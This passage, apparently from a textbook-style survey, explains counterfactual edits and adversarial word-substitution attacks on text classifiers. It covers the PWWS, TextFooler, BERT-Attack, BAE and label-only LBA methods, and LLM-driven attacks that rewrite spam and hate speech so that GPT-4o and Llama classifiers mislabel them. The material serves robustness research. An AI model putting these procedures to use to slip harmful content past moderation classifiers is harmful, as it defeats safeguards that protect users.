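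The ranking can also guide further editing. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* presents a method for making toxic comments harmless that first finds and replaces the toxic words, then uses the scores to restart the editing and preserve more of the original content.

### Debugging with MiCE

Ross and colleagues used MiCE to investigate a classifier's mistake on RACE, a reading-comprehension dataset. In the passage, George takes his friend Mark up in a small plane and performs tricks. Mark is terrified, and afterwards thanks George for "those two trips", meaning his first and his last. The question asks how many times Mark went up in the plane, and the classifier answered "twice" instead of "only once".

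With "only once" as the target, MiCE replaced "trips" with "tricks" in the closing dialogue, and the classifier gave the correct answer. The joke seems to have confused it, so Ross and colleagues suggested that a developer might investigate whether the classifier fails to understand non-literal language. One edit can't establish that, because the classifier might instead be matching "two" in the passage with the answer "twice". Testing it on other jokes, and on literal passages that contain misleading numbers, would help separate the two explanations.

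Patterns across many edits are stronger evidence. Ross and colleagues noticed that MiCE could make the IMDB classifier call an overwhelmingly positive review negative by changing its rating from 7/10 to 4/10. To find out whether this was typical, they took the 902 edits, out of 5,000, that changed at most 5% of the text. For each token t, they compared how often MiCE removed it with how often it occurred in the original reviews:

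removal ratio(t) = (removals of t / all removals) / (occurrences of t / all tokens)

An insertion ratio works the same way. (The paper prints the number of insertions as the denominator for removals too. This looks like a slip, and it doesn't affect the ranking.) They left out tokens that occurred fewer than ten times. These had the highest ratios:

| Target class | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
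| Positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
| Negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

When the target label is negative, the edits mainly remove ratings. Ross and colleagues conclude that when a review contains a score, the classifier may rely on the score alone. They call this a dataset artifact, a pattern in the training data that lets a model succeed without the ability the task is supposed to test.

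The analysis doesn't show how often the classifier relies on ratings. Ross and colleagues selected the smallest edits, which favoured reviews that a single token can flip, and a rating is an obvious candidate for that token. The insertions also depend partly on the editor, which learned from the same reviews that positive ones tend to end in high scores. Changing only the ratings in a random sample of reviews would measure their effect directly.

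Ross and colleagues also planted an artifact by putting the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the correct answer in 10% of the RACE training examples. The classifier trained on this data scored 84% on the test set, the same as one trained on the unmodified data, so accuracy did not reveal the problem. But 17.2% of MiCE's edits contained "interesting to note that". In one case, a passage stated that all of a man's children had gone to a certain university. MiCE inserted the phrase before a claim that three of them got good marks there, and the classifier's answer changed from "All" to "Three".

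Highlighting salient words in that passage could not have exposed the phrase, because the edit added it. This is probably the clearest advantage of edits over saliency scores. Ross and colleagues don't report how often the phrase appears in edits for the ordinary classifier, but such a specific phrase seems unlikely to appear in a sixth of them.

### Contrast sets

MiCE looks for places where a classifier's prediction changes. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, start instead from places where it *ought* to change. They define the local decision boundary around a text x as all texts within a distance ε of it, together with their true labels:

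{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

A contrast set is a sample from this collection, usually of texts whose true label differs from x's. Experts on the dataset write the edits without consulting a model, so that they don't reflect one model's quirks. In practice these experts also judge what counts as close, without calculating a distance. "A gripping film with superb costumes" could belong to a contrast set for the toy review, whereas "A tedious film with superb costumes" would be an adversarial example.

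A model is consistent on a contrast set if it classifies the original and all the edited versions correctly. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested models that were at or near the state of the art in 2020. The table shows four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy on original tests | Accuracy on edited versions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | sentiment of film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
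| PERSPECTRUM | whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| NLVR2 | whether a sentence is true of two images | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

Each IMDB set contains one edited review. BERT classified both the original and the edit correctly in 77.8% of sets, close to the roughly 79% (0.938 × 0.842) expected if the two results were independent. A correct prediction on a review was therefore no sign that BERT would also be correct after a small change to it.

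To check whether the edited texts were simply harder, the researchers took the test themselves, each on examples written by colleagues. On IMDB they scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits, so difficulty explains little of BERT's drop. On Quoref, a set of reading questions, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so those edits seem to have been somewhat harder.

Contrast sets can also reveal problems that an ordinary test score doesn't show. A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, had scored 95.7% on a standard test. Gardner and colleagues gave a parser of the same design pairs such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency". The "with" phrase belongs to "talks" in the first sentence and to "demanded" in the second. The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of cases.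 It mostly seemed to have a fixed preference for one attachment, regardless of the rest of the phrase.

Failing on a contrast set proves that the model's decision boundary is in the wrong place near that text, but passing proves much less because nobody can label every nearby text. Gardner and colleagues call this purely negative predictive power. Experts typically spend one to three minutes on each edit, or 17 to 50 hours on 1,000 edits, which is practical for a test set but too slow for explaining individual predictions on demand.

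### Do edits help people predict a model?

An edit can be correct and still teach its reader little. A common test of an explanation is simulatability, which is how well people can predict the model's output after seeing the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a controlled study of this kind with 32 trained undergraduates, who gave more than 2,100 responses. The models classified sentences from film reviews and census records, and the participants took two kinds of test:

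- In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions.
- In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the output for an altered version of an input, first without and then with an explanation of the model's prediction for the original.

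Hase and Bansal included enough of the model's errors that participants couldn't do well just by giving the true label. Participants saw one type of explanation at a time. LIME gave five important words or features with their weights. Decision Boundary showed a counterfactual edit in up to four steps, with the model's margin between the classes at each step. Composite combined LIME, the edit and two other explanations. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

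| | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% |
| Change with LIME | +0.99 (±9.58) | +11.25 (±8.83) |
| Change with Decision Boundary | −1.93 (±13.25) | +5.27 (±10.08) |
| Change with Composite | +3.80 (±11.09) | +0.33 (±10.30) |

Only LIME on census records had a statistically significant effect. On text, neither highlighted words nor edits clearly helped, and the study was too small to rank them. The interval for edits runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 11. The edits were also simpler than those of MiCE or TIGTEC, because the method chose them from random variations of the original. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports that many earlier studies had similarly negative results.

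Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. This weakens studies that collect only ratings, including the iFlip study, in which Wang and colleagues asked participants, among other things, whether an edited news article clearly supported its new label. A well-written sports article would score highly on that question even if the classifier had responded to a single stray word.

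*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) reports a more encouraging result outside text. Counterfactual images of a game made participants significantly more successful at identifying a flawed game-playing agent (p = 0.0011). The images came with highlights, and when participants rated which had helped more, the most common answer was "mostly highlights" (34%). Many reported using each to make sense of the other. However, recognising a flawed agent is a different task from predicting a text classifier's output, and the Composite explanations in Hase and Bansal's study had no clear benefit.

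There is also some evidence that people can learn things from edits that they would not have guessed. Madsen and colleagues report that people could not predict a model's behaviour on Polyjuice edits selected for their large effect on the prediction. This shows that the edits were surprising, but not that people who had seen some of them could predict the model's behaviour on the next one.

Studies from 2026 mostly test verbal explanations written by language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) shows a predictor the original input and the model's answer, then has it predict the model's answer to a changed question, with and without an explanation. The benefit of verbal lists of important words and of the model's own rationales varied with the model and the format. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) finds that self-explanations improve the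 predictions of both people and language models.

*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) reports less favourable results. It used five language models as predictors, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, and ordinary self-explanations did not improve their predictions. Explanations from models with extra training helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident counterfactuals that were often wrong. The editing loop avoids that error by testing each edit on the classifier, but a reader can still infer the wrong general rule from a correct edit. None of these three studies compares tested edits with highlighted words, so the main evidence on that comparison for text classifiers is still Hase and Bansal's inconclusive result.

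### Edits that nobody would write

A common objection to counterfactual edits is that an unnatural one, such as CLOSS's "I lovedoo mini series", reveals how the model behaves only on texts that nobody writes. Let d_N(x) be the distance to the nearest *natural* text with another prediction. Natural texts are only some of all possible texts, so

d\*(x) ≤ d_N(x)

An unnatural edit sets an upper limit on d\*(x) but not on d_N(x), because the nearest natural text across the boundary could be much further away. The classifier's response to strange input may also depend on chance details of training, as Hase, Xie and Bansal argued about texts with missing words. Retraining the classifier from a different random start and testing the edit again would give some indication of whether the edit's effect reflects anything the classifier learned from the data.

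Ross and colleagues require fluent edits for this reason, but their fluency score is only a partial safeguard. One of MiCE's edits turned a newsgroup post about New York stadiums into one where a team called the Atheists moves from stadium to stadium, because the target class included posts about atheism. The result is implausible, but a language model can easily guess a word that keeps recurring, and on average the newsgroup edits scored as slightly more predictable than the originals.

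Even so, the stadium edit suggests that the word "Atheists" may outweigh everything else in a post, which is testable on natural posts. An edit that contradicted the rest of its passage similarly revealed the planted phrase in the RACE experiment. Unnatural edits are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about a classifier, provided someone tests those hypotheses on ordinary texts. The edits also matter in their own right if the classifier accepts input from strangers, since an attacker can submit any text.

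## Attacking a classifier by replacing salient words with near-synonyms

An attacker wants to change a classifier's prediction but not the true label. Writing c(x) for the true label of a text x, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, require an edited text z to satisfy

f(z) ≠ c(z) = c(x) = f(x) and d(x, z) < ε

where ε limits the distance between the two texts. In the toy review, "tedious" meets these conditions, while "gripping" changes c along with f.

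A program can compute f and d, but c requires a competent reader. Attacks therefore replace the condition c(z) = c(x) with checks a program can run, such as whether the new word is a listed synonym, has the same part of speech, or leaves the sentence vector nearly unchanged. The rest of the editing loop stays the same. The attacks below use only the classifier's outputs, whereas HotFlip needs gradients. Researchers publish them as robustness tests and normally run them only on texts the classifier labels correctly.

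### PWWS

Probability Weighted Word Saliency, or PWWS, takes its replacements from WordNet, a large database of English words and their synonyms. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, describe it for a text x with true label y:

1. Replace each word i in turn with a token for unknown words. The saliency score is the drop in probability, S_i = p(y | x) − p(y | x with word i unknown).
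2. Try every WordNet synonym of word i in the original text and keep the one that lowers p(y | x) most. Call this drop ΔP_i.
3. Give each word the priority H_i = ΔP_i · exp(S_i) / Σ_j exp(S_j).
4. Make the chosen replacements in order of priority until the prediction changes.

Names have no synonyms, so PWWS replaces a place name with the most frequent of the place names that never occur in texts of the true class. It treats other kinds of names the same way. Ren and colleagues regard this as a slight change in meaning, though it alters the facts in the text.

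Suppose that WordNet lists "tedious" as a synonym for "dull" and "splendid" as a synonym for "superb", and that "splendid" has a weight of +1.7 and the unknown token a weight of 0. "Dull" then has a saliency of 0.44 and a ΔP of 0.39, and its priority is 0.096. "Superb" has a saliency of −0.26 and a ΔP of 0.05, and its priority is 0.006. PWWS therefore replaces "dull" with "tedious" first, and this replacement alone changes the prediction.

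The saliency scores influence the order less than the name of the method suggests. Two words in the same text can differ in saliency by at most 1, so the exponential can weight one at most e (about 2.7) times as heavily as the other. The ratio between their ΔP values has no such limit, and in the toy review ΔP is eight times as large for "dull" as for "superb".

PWWS also chooses all its replacements in advance, based on the unedited text, so it doesn't adapt if one swap changes the effect of the next. This preparation takes many queries, about n(m + 1) for a text of n words with m synonyms each.

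In the 2019 experiments, PWWS cut the accuracy of a convolutional network on IMDB reviews from 86.6% to 5.5% by replacing 3.8% of the words. On AG News, it replaced 16.8% of the words but cut a similar network's accuracy only from 90.6% to 56.7%. In one news item, PWWS replaced "nuclear" with "atomic", and the classifier changed its label from science and technology to world news. The story was about how South Korea's allies reacted to its uranium experiments, so a reader might have labelled the original as world news too.

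### TextFooler

TextFooler chooses each replacement on the text as it stands after the earlier ones. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, rank words by leave-one-out, with one addition. Let x∖i be the text without word i. If the deletion changes the prediction to another class ȳ, the score also includes the gain of that class:

I_i = [p(y | x) − p(y | x∖i)] + [p(ȳ | x∖i) − p(ȳ | x)]

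Deleting "dull" from the toy review lowers P(negative) by 0.44 and raises P(positive) by the same amount, so the score is 0.88. The second term moves words that can flip the prediction by their absence towards the top of the list. TextFooler then drops stop words, very common words such as "the", because replacing them tends to break the grammar. It works through the remaining words from the highest score down:

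1. Take the 50 nearest neighbours of the word by cosine similarity, and discard any below 0.7. The word vectors come from a collection that its makers adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
2. Keep the candidates with the same part of speech as the original word.
3. Insert each candidate into the text. Keep it if the Universal Sentence Encoder gives a similarity above a threshold.
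4. Query the classifier with each remaining version.
5. If any of them changes the prediction, return the one most similar to the original text. Otherwise keep the replacement that lowers p(y) most and go on to the next word.

TextFooler attacked a film review that read "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". Replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" was enough to change a recurrent network's classification. The checks miss some bad substitutions. In a sentence about a man who shows ransom money to someone, TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" because the two verbs share one sense, but it wasn't the sense used there.

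TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%, fooling it on 85% of the reviews it had classified correctly. On a dataset of genuine and fake news, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier call a genuine article fake, but much harder to make it call a fake article genuine.

### Replacements from a masked language model

WordNet and word vectors offer the same synonyms for a word wherever it occurs. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) point out in *BAE* that "poor" in a complaint about restaurant service might therefore become "broke". BAE and BERT-Attack, also from 2020, instead use BERT to suggest words that fit the context.

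*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by how much the classifier's score for the true label falls when a mask token replaces them. It edits only a fixed share of the words, starting with the highest-ranked. To find candidate replacements, it feeds the whole text to BERT without masking anything and takes BERT's most likely predictions at each position. Leaving the original word visible keeps the predictions closer to its meaning. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit the gap equally well. Because nothing is masked, a single forward pass also provides the candidates for every position.

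BERT splits rare words into pieces, which makes them harder to replace. With 48 predictions per piece, a word of three pieces has 110,592 possible combinations, so the attack ranks them by perplexity and keeps the best. It also removes stop words and, for sentiment tasks, uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, because BERT rates "good" and "bad" as equally likely in most sentences.

Li and colleagues compared BERT-Attack with TextFooler on BERT classifiers:

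| Dataset | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | Words changed | Queries | After BERT-Attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.6% | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 |

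The final accuracies are close, but BERT-Attack changes fewer words and uses about 40% to 65% fewer queries. It saves some queries by stopping at the first candidate that works, whereas TextFooler tests all the candidates for a word and then picks the most similar. BERT-Attack also imposes fewer checks, which makes some of its edits worse. One edit changed the meaning of a sentence by replacing "some rooms have balconies" with "many rooms have balconies".

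BAE ranks words by the effect of deleting them, replaces the chosen word with a mask token and takes BERT's 50 most likely fillings. It then filters these by part of speech and sentence similarity. The filters have to remove more unsuitable words than in BERT-Attack because the original word is missing from BERT's input. In "A ___ film with superb costumes", for example, nothing makes "tedious" a more likely filling than "gripping". On the other hand, BAE runs BERT again after every replacement, so each new word also fits the earlier ones.

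BAE can also insert words, by placing a mask token next to a salient word instead of replacing it. One positive review read "This film offers many delights and surprises". After BAE inserted "lovely", "platform" and "pleasant", BERT classified it as negative, although two of the three new words are praise. On IMDB, BAE's replacements alone reduced BERT's accuracy to 46%, while TextFooler reduced it to 32%. When BAE both replaced and inserted at the same position, accuracy fell to 16%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that replacements work less well on BERT because the classifier and the model that proposes the words started from the same weights.

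### What the constraints cost an attack

These papers used different classifiers, samples and thresholds, so their figures don't show which attack is strongest. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran all four attacks on the same BERT model. They fine-tuned it separately on AG News, where it reached 94.6% accuracy, and on Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words, where it reached 97.3%. They drew 1,000 test texts from each dataset.

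| Attack | Source of candidates | Constraints | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest word vectors | word similarity ≥ 0.5, sentence similarity ≥ 0.878 | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | none beyond the synonym list | 65.0% | 92.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 48 predictions from BERT, word visible | sentence similarity ≥ 0.2, at most 40% of words changed | 79.4% | 93.5% |
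| BAE | 50 predictions from BERT, word masked | sentence similarity ≥ 0.936 | 14.3% | 31.5% |

The attacks came from TextAttack, and some of their settings differ from those in the original papers. For example, Jin and colleagues give 0.7 for word similarity, and Garg and Ramakrishnan give 0.8 for sentence similarity. TextAttack's version of PWWS proposes only WordNet synonyms, so it omits the name swaps.

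BERT-Attack and BAE draw candidates from similar sources, but BERT-Attack succeeds more than five times as often on AG News. The main difference is the sentence threshold. A stricter threshold only removes candidates, so an exhaustive search could lose successes but not gain any. Suppose that in the toy review "tedious" has a word similarity of 0.6 to "dull", and "boring", with a weight of −1.9, has a similarity of 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 allows "tedious", which flips the prediction. A threshold of 0.8 allows only "boring", which moves the sum from −0.5 to −0.4, so the prediction stays negative.

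The words that pass a strict filter may also work poorly in an attack, because a classifier tends to treat close, common synonyms alike. Hauser and colleagues counted how often each word occurs in the training data. On AG News, the median count was 736 for the words that TextFooler removed and 18 for those it inserted. For BAE, the medians were 617 and 4. These attacks evidently succeed largely by inserting words that the classifier has rarely seen in training, much as the toy model has barely learned "tedious". BERT-Attack is an exception, with medians of 585 and 344. Its loose constraints let it use common words that point to another class. Of the words it removed, 66% were relatively most frequent in the true class, compared with 23% of the words it inserted.

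To make the attacks more comparable, Hauser and colleagues required a word similarity of at least 0.5 in every attack. On AG News, success rates fell to 16.4% for PWWS, 20.7% for BERT-Attack and 0.3% for BAE. A BAE replacement now had to be among BERT's predictions, lie near the original word in the vector space and barely change the sentence vector, and very few words meet all three conditions.

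TextFooler already had the word constraint, but its sentence check turned out to be weak. The check compares each new version with the *previous* one, so the text can drift. A cosine similarity of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of 28.6 degrees between two sentence vectors. Two swaps that each use the full allowance in the same direction add up to 57.2 degrees, or a similarity of 0.54, and three bring it down to 0.07. Hauser and colleagues changed the check so that it always compares with the original, then tightened the thresholds:

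| TextFooler's constraints | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Word ≥ 0.5, no sentence check | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Word ≥ 0.5, sentence ≥ 0.878 to the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Word ≥ 0.5, sentence ≥ 0.878 to the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| Word ≥ 0.7, sentence ≥ 0.85 to the original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| Word ≥ 0.7, sentence ≥ 0.90 to the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| Word ≥ 0.8, sentence ≥ 0.90 to the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

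With the same ranking and the same 50 neighbours, the success rate on one classifier thus ranges from 7.5% to 88.8%, depending on the constraints. A success rate therefore means little unless the constraints are reported with it. Hauser and colleagues consider even the tighter constraints in this table fairly lenient, since human raters rejected most of the attacks' swaps.

### Ranking words with a proxy

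TextFooler makes 215 queries to rank the words of a 215-word IMDB review by importance before it tries any replacement. *Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le et al., 2020) ranks the words with a proxy model instead, and queries the target model only to test replacements.

The attacker doesn't have the target's training data, so the proxy learns from a related dataset. To attack a classifier of film reviews, for example, Hossam and colleagues trained the proxy on Yelp reviews of businesses. It has two parts. A selector network E picks k words from a text, and a classifier must predict the label from those words alone. Training looks for the selector that maximises

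I(X_S; Y), where S is the set of k words that E picks from the text X

The mutual information I measures how much the selected words X_S reveal about the label Y. After training, the attacker discards the proxy's classifier and uses the selector's scores to rank the words in the target's texts. The attacker then replaces words using TextFooler's method.

Explain2Attack reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 11.3% with an average of 874 queries, compared with 11.9% and 981 queries for TextFooler. The difference of 107 queries is only about half the number that TextFooler uses for deletions. Explain2Attack presumably used the other half on additional replacements, because it changed an average of 22 words per review and TextFooler 18.7. The borrowed ranking is therefore usable but somewhat worse than one from the target itself. On film-review sentences of about 20 words, where there are few deletions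 to avoid, Explain2Attack used slightly more queries than TextFooler (184 against 182). Hossam and colleagues also report results for the related dataset that worked best against each target, and an attacker would have to guess which one that is.

Transferring the word ranking works better than transferring finished texts. When Jin and colleagues took IMDB reviews that fooled one classifier and gave them to another, the second still classified 75% to 90% of them correctly. Explain2Attack avoids this problem by testing its replacements on the target, so it still needs the target's probabilities to tell which replacement comes closest to working.

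### When the classifier returns only a label

Many services return the predicted class and nothing else, which makes deletion scores almost useless.

A LIME-style local explanation can still rank the words, because it removes many of them at once. Suppose again that the text is "A dreary, lifeless film", and that the classifier predicts negative if either adjective is present. The attacker queries many versions of the text, keeping each word with a probability of one half. All the versions with "dreary" are negative, but only half of those without it are, a difference of 0.5. The difference is also 0.5 for "lifeless", and it is 0 for "film". A regression fitted to these labels would therefore rank both adjectives highest without using the classifier's probabilities.

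A drawback of LIME is that it needs many queries. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) uses LIME to find the words to change, though not specifically for label-only access. It replaces them with WordNet synonyms, first one and then more, and tests each new sentence on the target.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, take a different approach and learn which positions matter while the attack is running. Label-only attacks usually work in the opposite direction from TextFooler: they begin with a heavily edited text that already fools the classifier and then repair it. LBA proceeds as follows:

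1. Replace random words with random synonyms of the same part of speech until the label changes, then restore as many original words as possible.
2. Pick one of the positions that still differ from the original and propose another synonym there.
3. Calculate an acceptance rate for the proposal, and compare it with a random number. If the proposal loses, discard it without querying the classifier.
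4. If it wins, continue from the new text and query the classifier. If the label is still wrong, restore further original words where possible and update the record of the best text.
5. Return to step 2 until the query budget runs out.

The acceptance rate for moving from the current text z to a proposal z′ has the form of Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from a distribution that nobody can write down directly:

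α = min(1, [π(z′) · g(z | z′)] / [π(z) · g(z′ | z)])

π(z′) = Q(z′) · exp(k_j) / Σ_t exp(k_t)

Here g depends on how similar the two texts are to the original, and Q combines similarity, the number of changed words, grammar and perplexity. The count k_j is the number of adversarial examples found so far in which position j was changed. If one position was changed in six examples and another in four, the exponential gives the first e², or about 7.4, times the weight of the second.

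These counts are effectively a saliency score, built from label changes instead of probabilities. Unlike TextFooler, LBA starts with no scores and revises them throughout the attack. Its sampling can also return to a position it has already changed. Guo and colleagues argue that earlier label-only attacks waste queries because they fix one position after another and never revisit them.

### Attacks on large language models

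Guo and colleagues used LBA to attack six models, ranging from BERT to Llama 2 and GPT-4o. They report that it outperformed earlier label-only attacks across four datasets on every measure they used. Synonym swaps guided by word importance are therefore still used against language models that classify texts from a prompt.

Dynamic Deceptor, the attack in *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), uses no numerical scores. It also works from labels alone, and it assigns the parts of the editing loop to language models. One model writes an explanation of why the target probably chose its label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the text. A fourth rates how similar the result is to the original. If the target still gives the right label or the rating is too low, the models receive feedback and try again, for up to eight rounds. The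 attack therefore queries the target roughly ten times per text at most, whereas TextFooler needs hundreds or thousands of queries. Running the language models costs an average of $0.070 per text with GPT-4o in all the roles.

A cheaper version, Static Deceptor, costs $0.015 per text and has no separate explanation. It gives the rewriting model the same instructions each time and tells it whether the last attempt fooled the target and was similar enough to the original text. The table shows success rates on texts that the target had classified correctly. In the last column, GPT-4o used the dynamic attack on Llama-3-70B, and in the other columns each model attacked itself.

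| Dataset | GPT-4o, dynamic | GPT-4o, static | Llama-3-70B, dynamic | Llama-3-70B, static | Llama-3-70B, attacked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% | 53.1% |
| Spam messages | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% | 53.0% |
| False statements (LIAR) | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% | 60.9% |

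The similarity rating, which replaces the sentence threshold, explains some of these differences. Llama-3-70B gave high ratings to its own spam rewrites even when they were much shorter and kept only fragments of the message. When GPT-4o was both attacker and judge, the dynamic attack's success rate against the same target fell on all five datasets, with the largest drop on LIAR, from 100% to 60.9%. GPT-4o may be worse than Llama at attacking Llama, but Sultana and colleagues recommend it as the judge because they found its ratings more reliable. The LIAR results are also uncertain because a rewrite that softens a false claim may make it true, in which case the target's new label would be correct.

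Sultana and colleagues also ran PromptAttack, an earlier method in which a language model adds typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases without any feedback from the target model. Even without its usual quality filters, it succeeded on at most 1.2% of the texts against these two models, both from 2024.

It is less clear whether the explanation in Dynamic Deceptor does the job of a word ranking. Like the word lists in FIZLE, it is a guess about why the target chose its label, and nobody checks it against the target's behaviour. With GPT-4o, the dynamic version beat the static one by 26 percentage points on SMS spam but by less than five on each of the other datasets, at nearly five times the cost. With Llama-3-70B, it did worse than the static version on both spam datasets. Feedback on whether an attempt worked seems to account for most of the success. Sultana and colleagues did not test the ranking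 directly by passing measured word scores to the rewriting model.

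## How much the importance ranking contributes

Nearly all the methods described so far begin by ranking words by their importance to the classifier. To test whether the ranking helps, researchers run a method with its usual ranking and again with a random one, keeping everything else the same. A good ranking might raise the flip rate, make the edits smaller or save queries. A rough calculation shows why it can do one of these without the others.

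Suppose that a review has n words and that k of them are decisive, in the sense that the right replacement for any one of them would flip the prediction. The loop works through the words in order and tests T replacements for each. A perfect ranking puts a decisive word first, but leave-one-out needs about n queries to produce it. In a random order, the first decisive word comes at position (n + 1)/(k + 1) on average. The expected numbers of queries are therefore

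ranked order: n + T

random order: T (n + 1) / (k + 1)

For a 200-word review with five replacements per word, the ranked order takes 205 queries. A random order takes about 503 if only one word is decisive, but about 101 if nine are, in which case ranking uses more queries than it saves. Even with nine decisive words, the random order tries about 20 words before the prediction flips, so a loop that keeps the best replacement at each position may leave 20 words changed instead of one.

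The flip rate is the same for both orders because the loop eventually reaches a decisive word in either order. The order matters if the loop may change only a few words. With nine decisive words and a limit of ten changes, a random order succeeds in only 38% of cases.

### Smaller edits

In MiCE, which hides words and has a trained editor refill them, Ross and colleagues compared gradient scores with a random choice of words:

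| Dataset | Flip rate, random | Flip rate, gradient | Words changed, random | Words changed, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 100% | 100% | 25.7% | 17.3% |
| Newsgroups | 96.8% | 99.2% | 37.8% | 26.1% |
| RACE | 79.9% | 91.5% | 44.0% | 33.1% |

On IMDB, the random version already had the maximum flip rate, so the gradient scores helped only by making the edits smaller. On RACE, the hardest of the three tasks, using gradient scores also produced edits for many texts where the random version found none.

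This comparison may not test how well the ranking guides the search. Ross and colleagues say the random version hides random words while the editor is being trained, and they mention no change to the later search. The gain may therefore come from training the editor on words closely tied to the label. Even training on randomly hidden words cut the share of words changed on IMDB by ten points from the untrained editor's 36.0%.

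TIGTEC, which replaces one token at a time, offers a more direct test because its ranking only determines where it searches. Bhan and colleagues report a success rate of 92.0% with 9.4% of words changed when the scores are random, compared with 96.2% and 4.2% when they are attention weights. SHAP did about as well as attention. In a review of average length, this means changing five words with random scores and two with attention weights.

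These figures come from 100 runs, each on only 20 reviews, in which Bhan and colleagues were searching for good settings. Other settings also varied between runs, and the success rates had a standard deviation of 14 points with random scores and 7 with attention. The difference in edit size is statistically significant at the 1% level, and the difference in success rate only at the 10% level. Such a search also tends to return to combinations that have worked, so the runs with random scores may have had worse values for the other settings.

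*Breaking BERT* (2021) seems to contradict the finding that rankings make edits smaller. It attacks models that find names in a text and label them as people, places and so on. With a ranking, the attack succeeded on 37.3% of the texts and changed 13.8% of the words on average, compared with 9.5% and 6.9% without one. The paper concludes that the attack needs fewer changes without the ranking. More likely, the average is lower because it covers only successful attacks, and an attack that rarely succeeds does so mainly on texts that need little change. The same effect would make the comparison on RACE look less favourable to gradients than it should, because the gradient version also flipped harder texts.

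### Success and queries in attacks

Jin and colleagues tested the importance ranking in TextFooler by replacing the same share of words but choosing them at random. BERT's accuracy under attack rose by more than 45 points on all three datasets tested, so the attack lost most of its effect.

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) found much smaller differences. They varied only the search method, keeping the permitted replacements and the constraints fixed and setting no limit on queries. The table shows success rates against BERT, with the average number of queries in brackets. MR consists of single sentences from film reviews. HowNet is a dictionary that breaks word meanings into basic units, so words with the same units can replace each other.

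| Order of the words | Yelp, word vectors | Yelp, HowNet | Yelp, WordNet | MR, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) | 48.8% (49) |
| Gradient norm | 33.2% (55) | 77.6% (189) | 53.7% (94) | 56.6% (46) |
| Effect of deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) | 53.6% (59) |
| PWWS | 35.3% (259) | 95.1% (1,300) | 58.2% (395) | 73.6% (205) |
| No ranking, best swap anywhere | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) | 78.6% (214) |

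Ranking by deletion raised the success rate on Yelp reviews by less than half a percentage point with WordNet synonyms, while doubling the number of queries. With HowNet, it raised the rate by almost 20 points.

The two studies are compatible because they restrict the random version differently. Jin and colleagues let it change only as many words as TextFooler had needed, while the benchmark let it replace every word that had a permitted replacement. In the benchmark, the order could not affect the outcome if a classifier simply added up word weights, because every word would end up with the same replacement. The large gain with HowNet must therefore come from interactions between words or from the constraints on the whole text. HowNet offers many replacements, and a random order may use up the permitted difference from the original on words that don't affect the classification.

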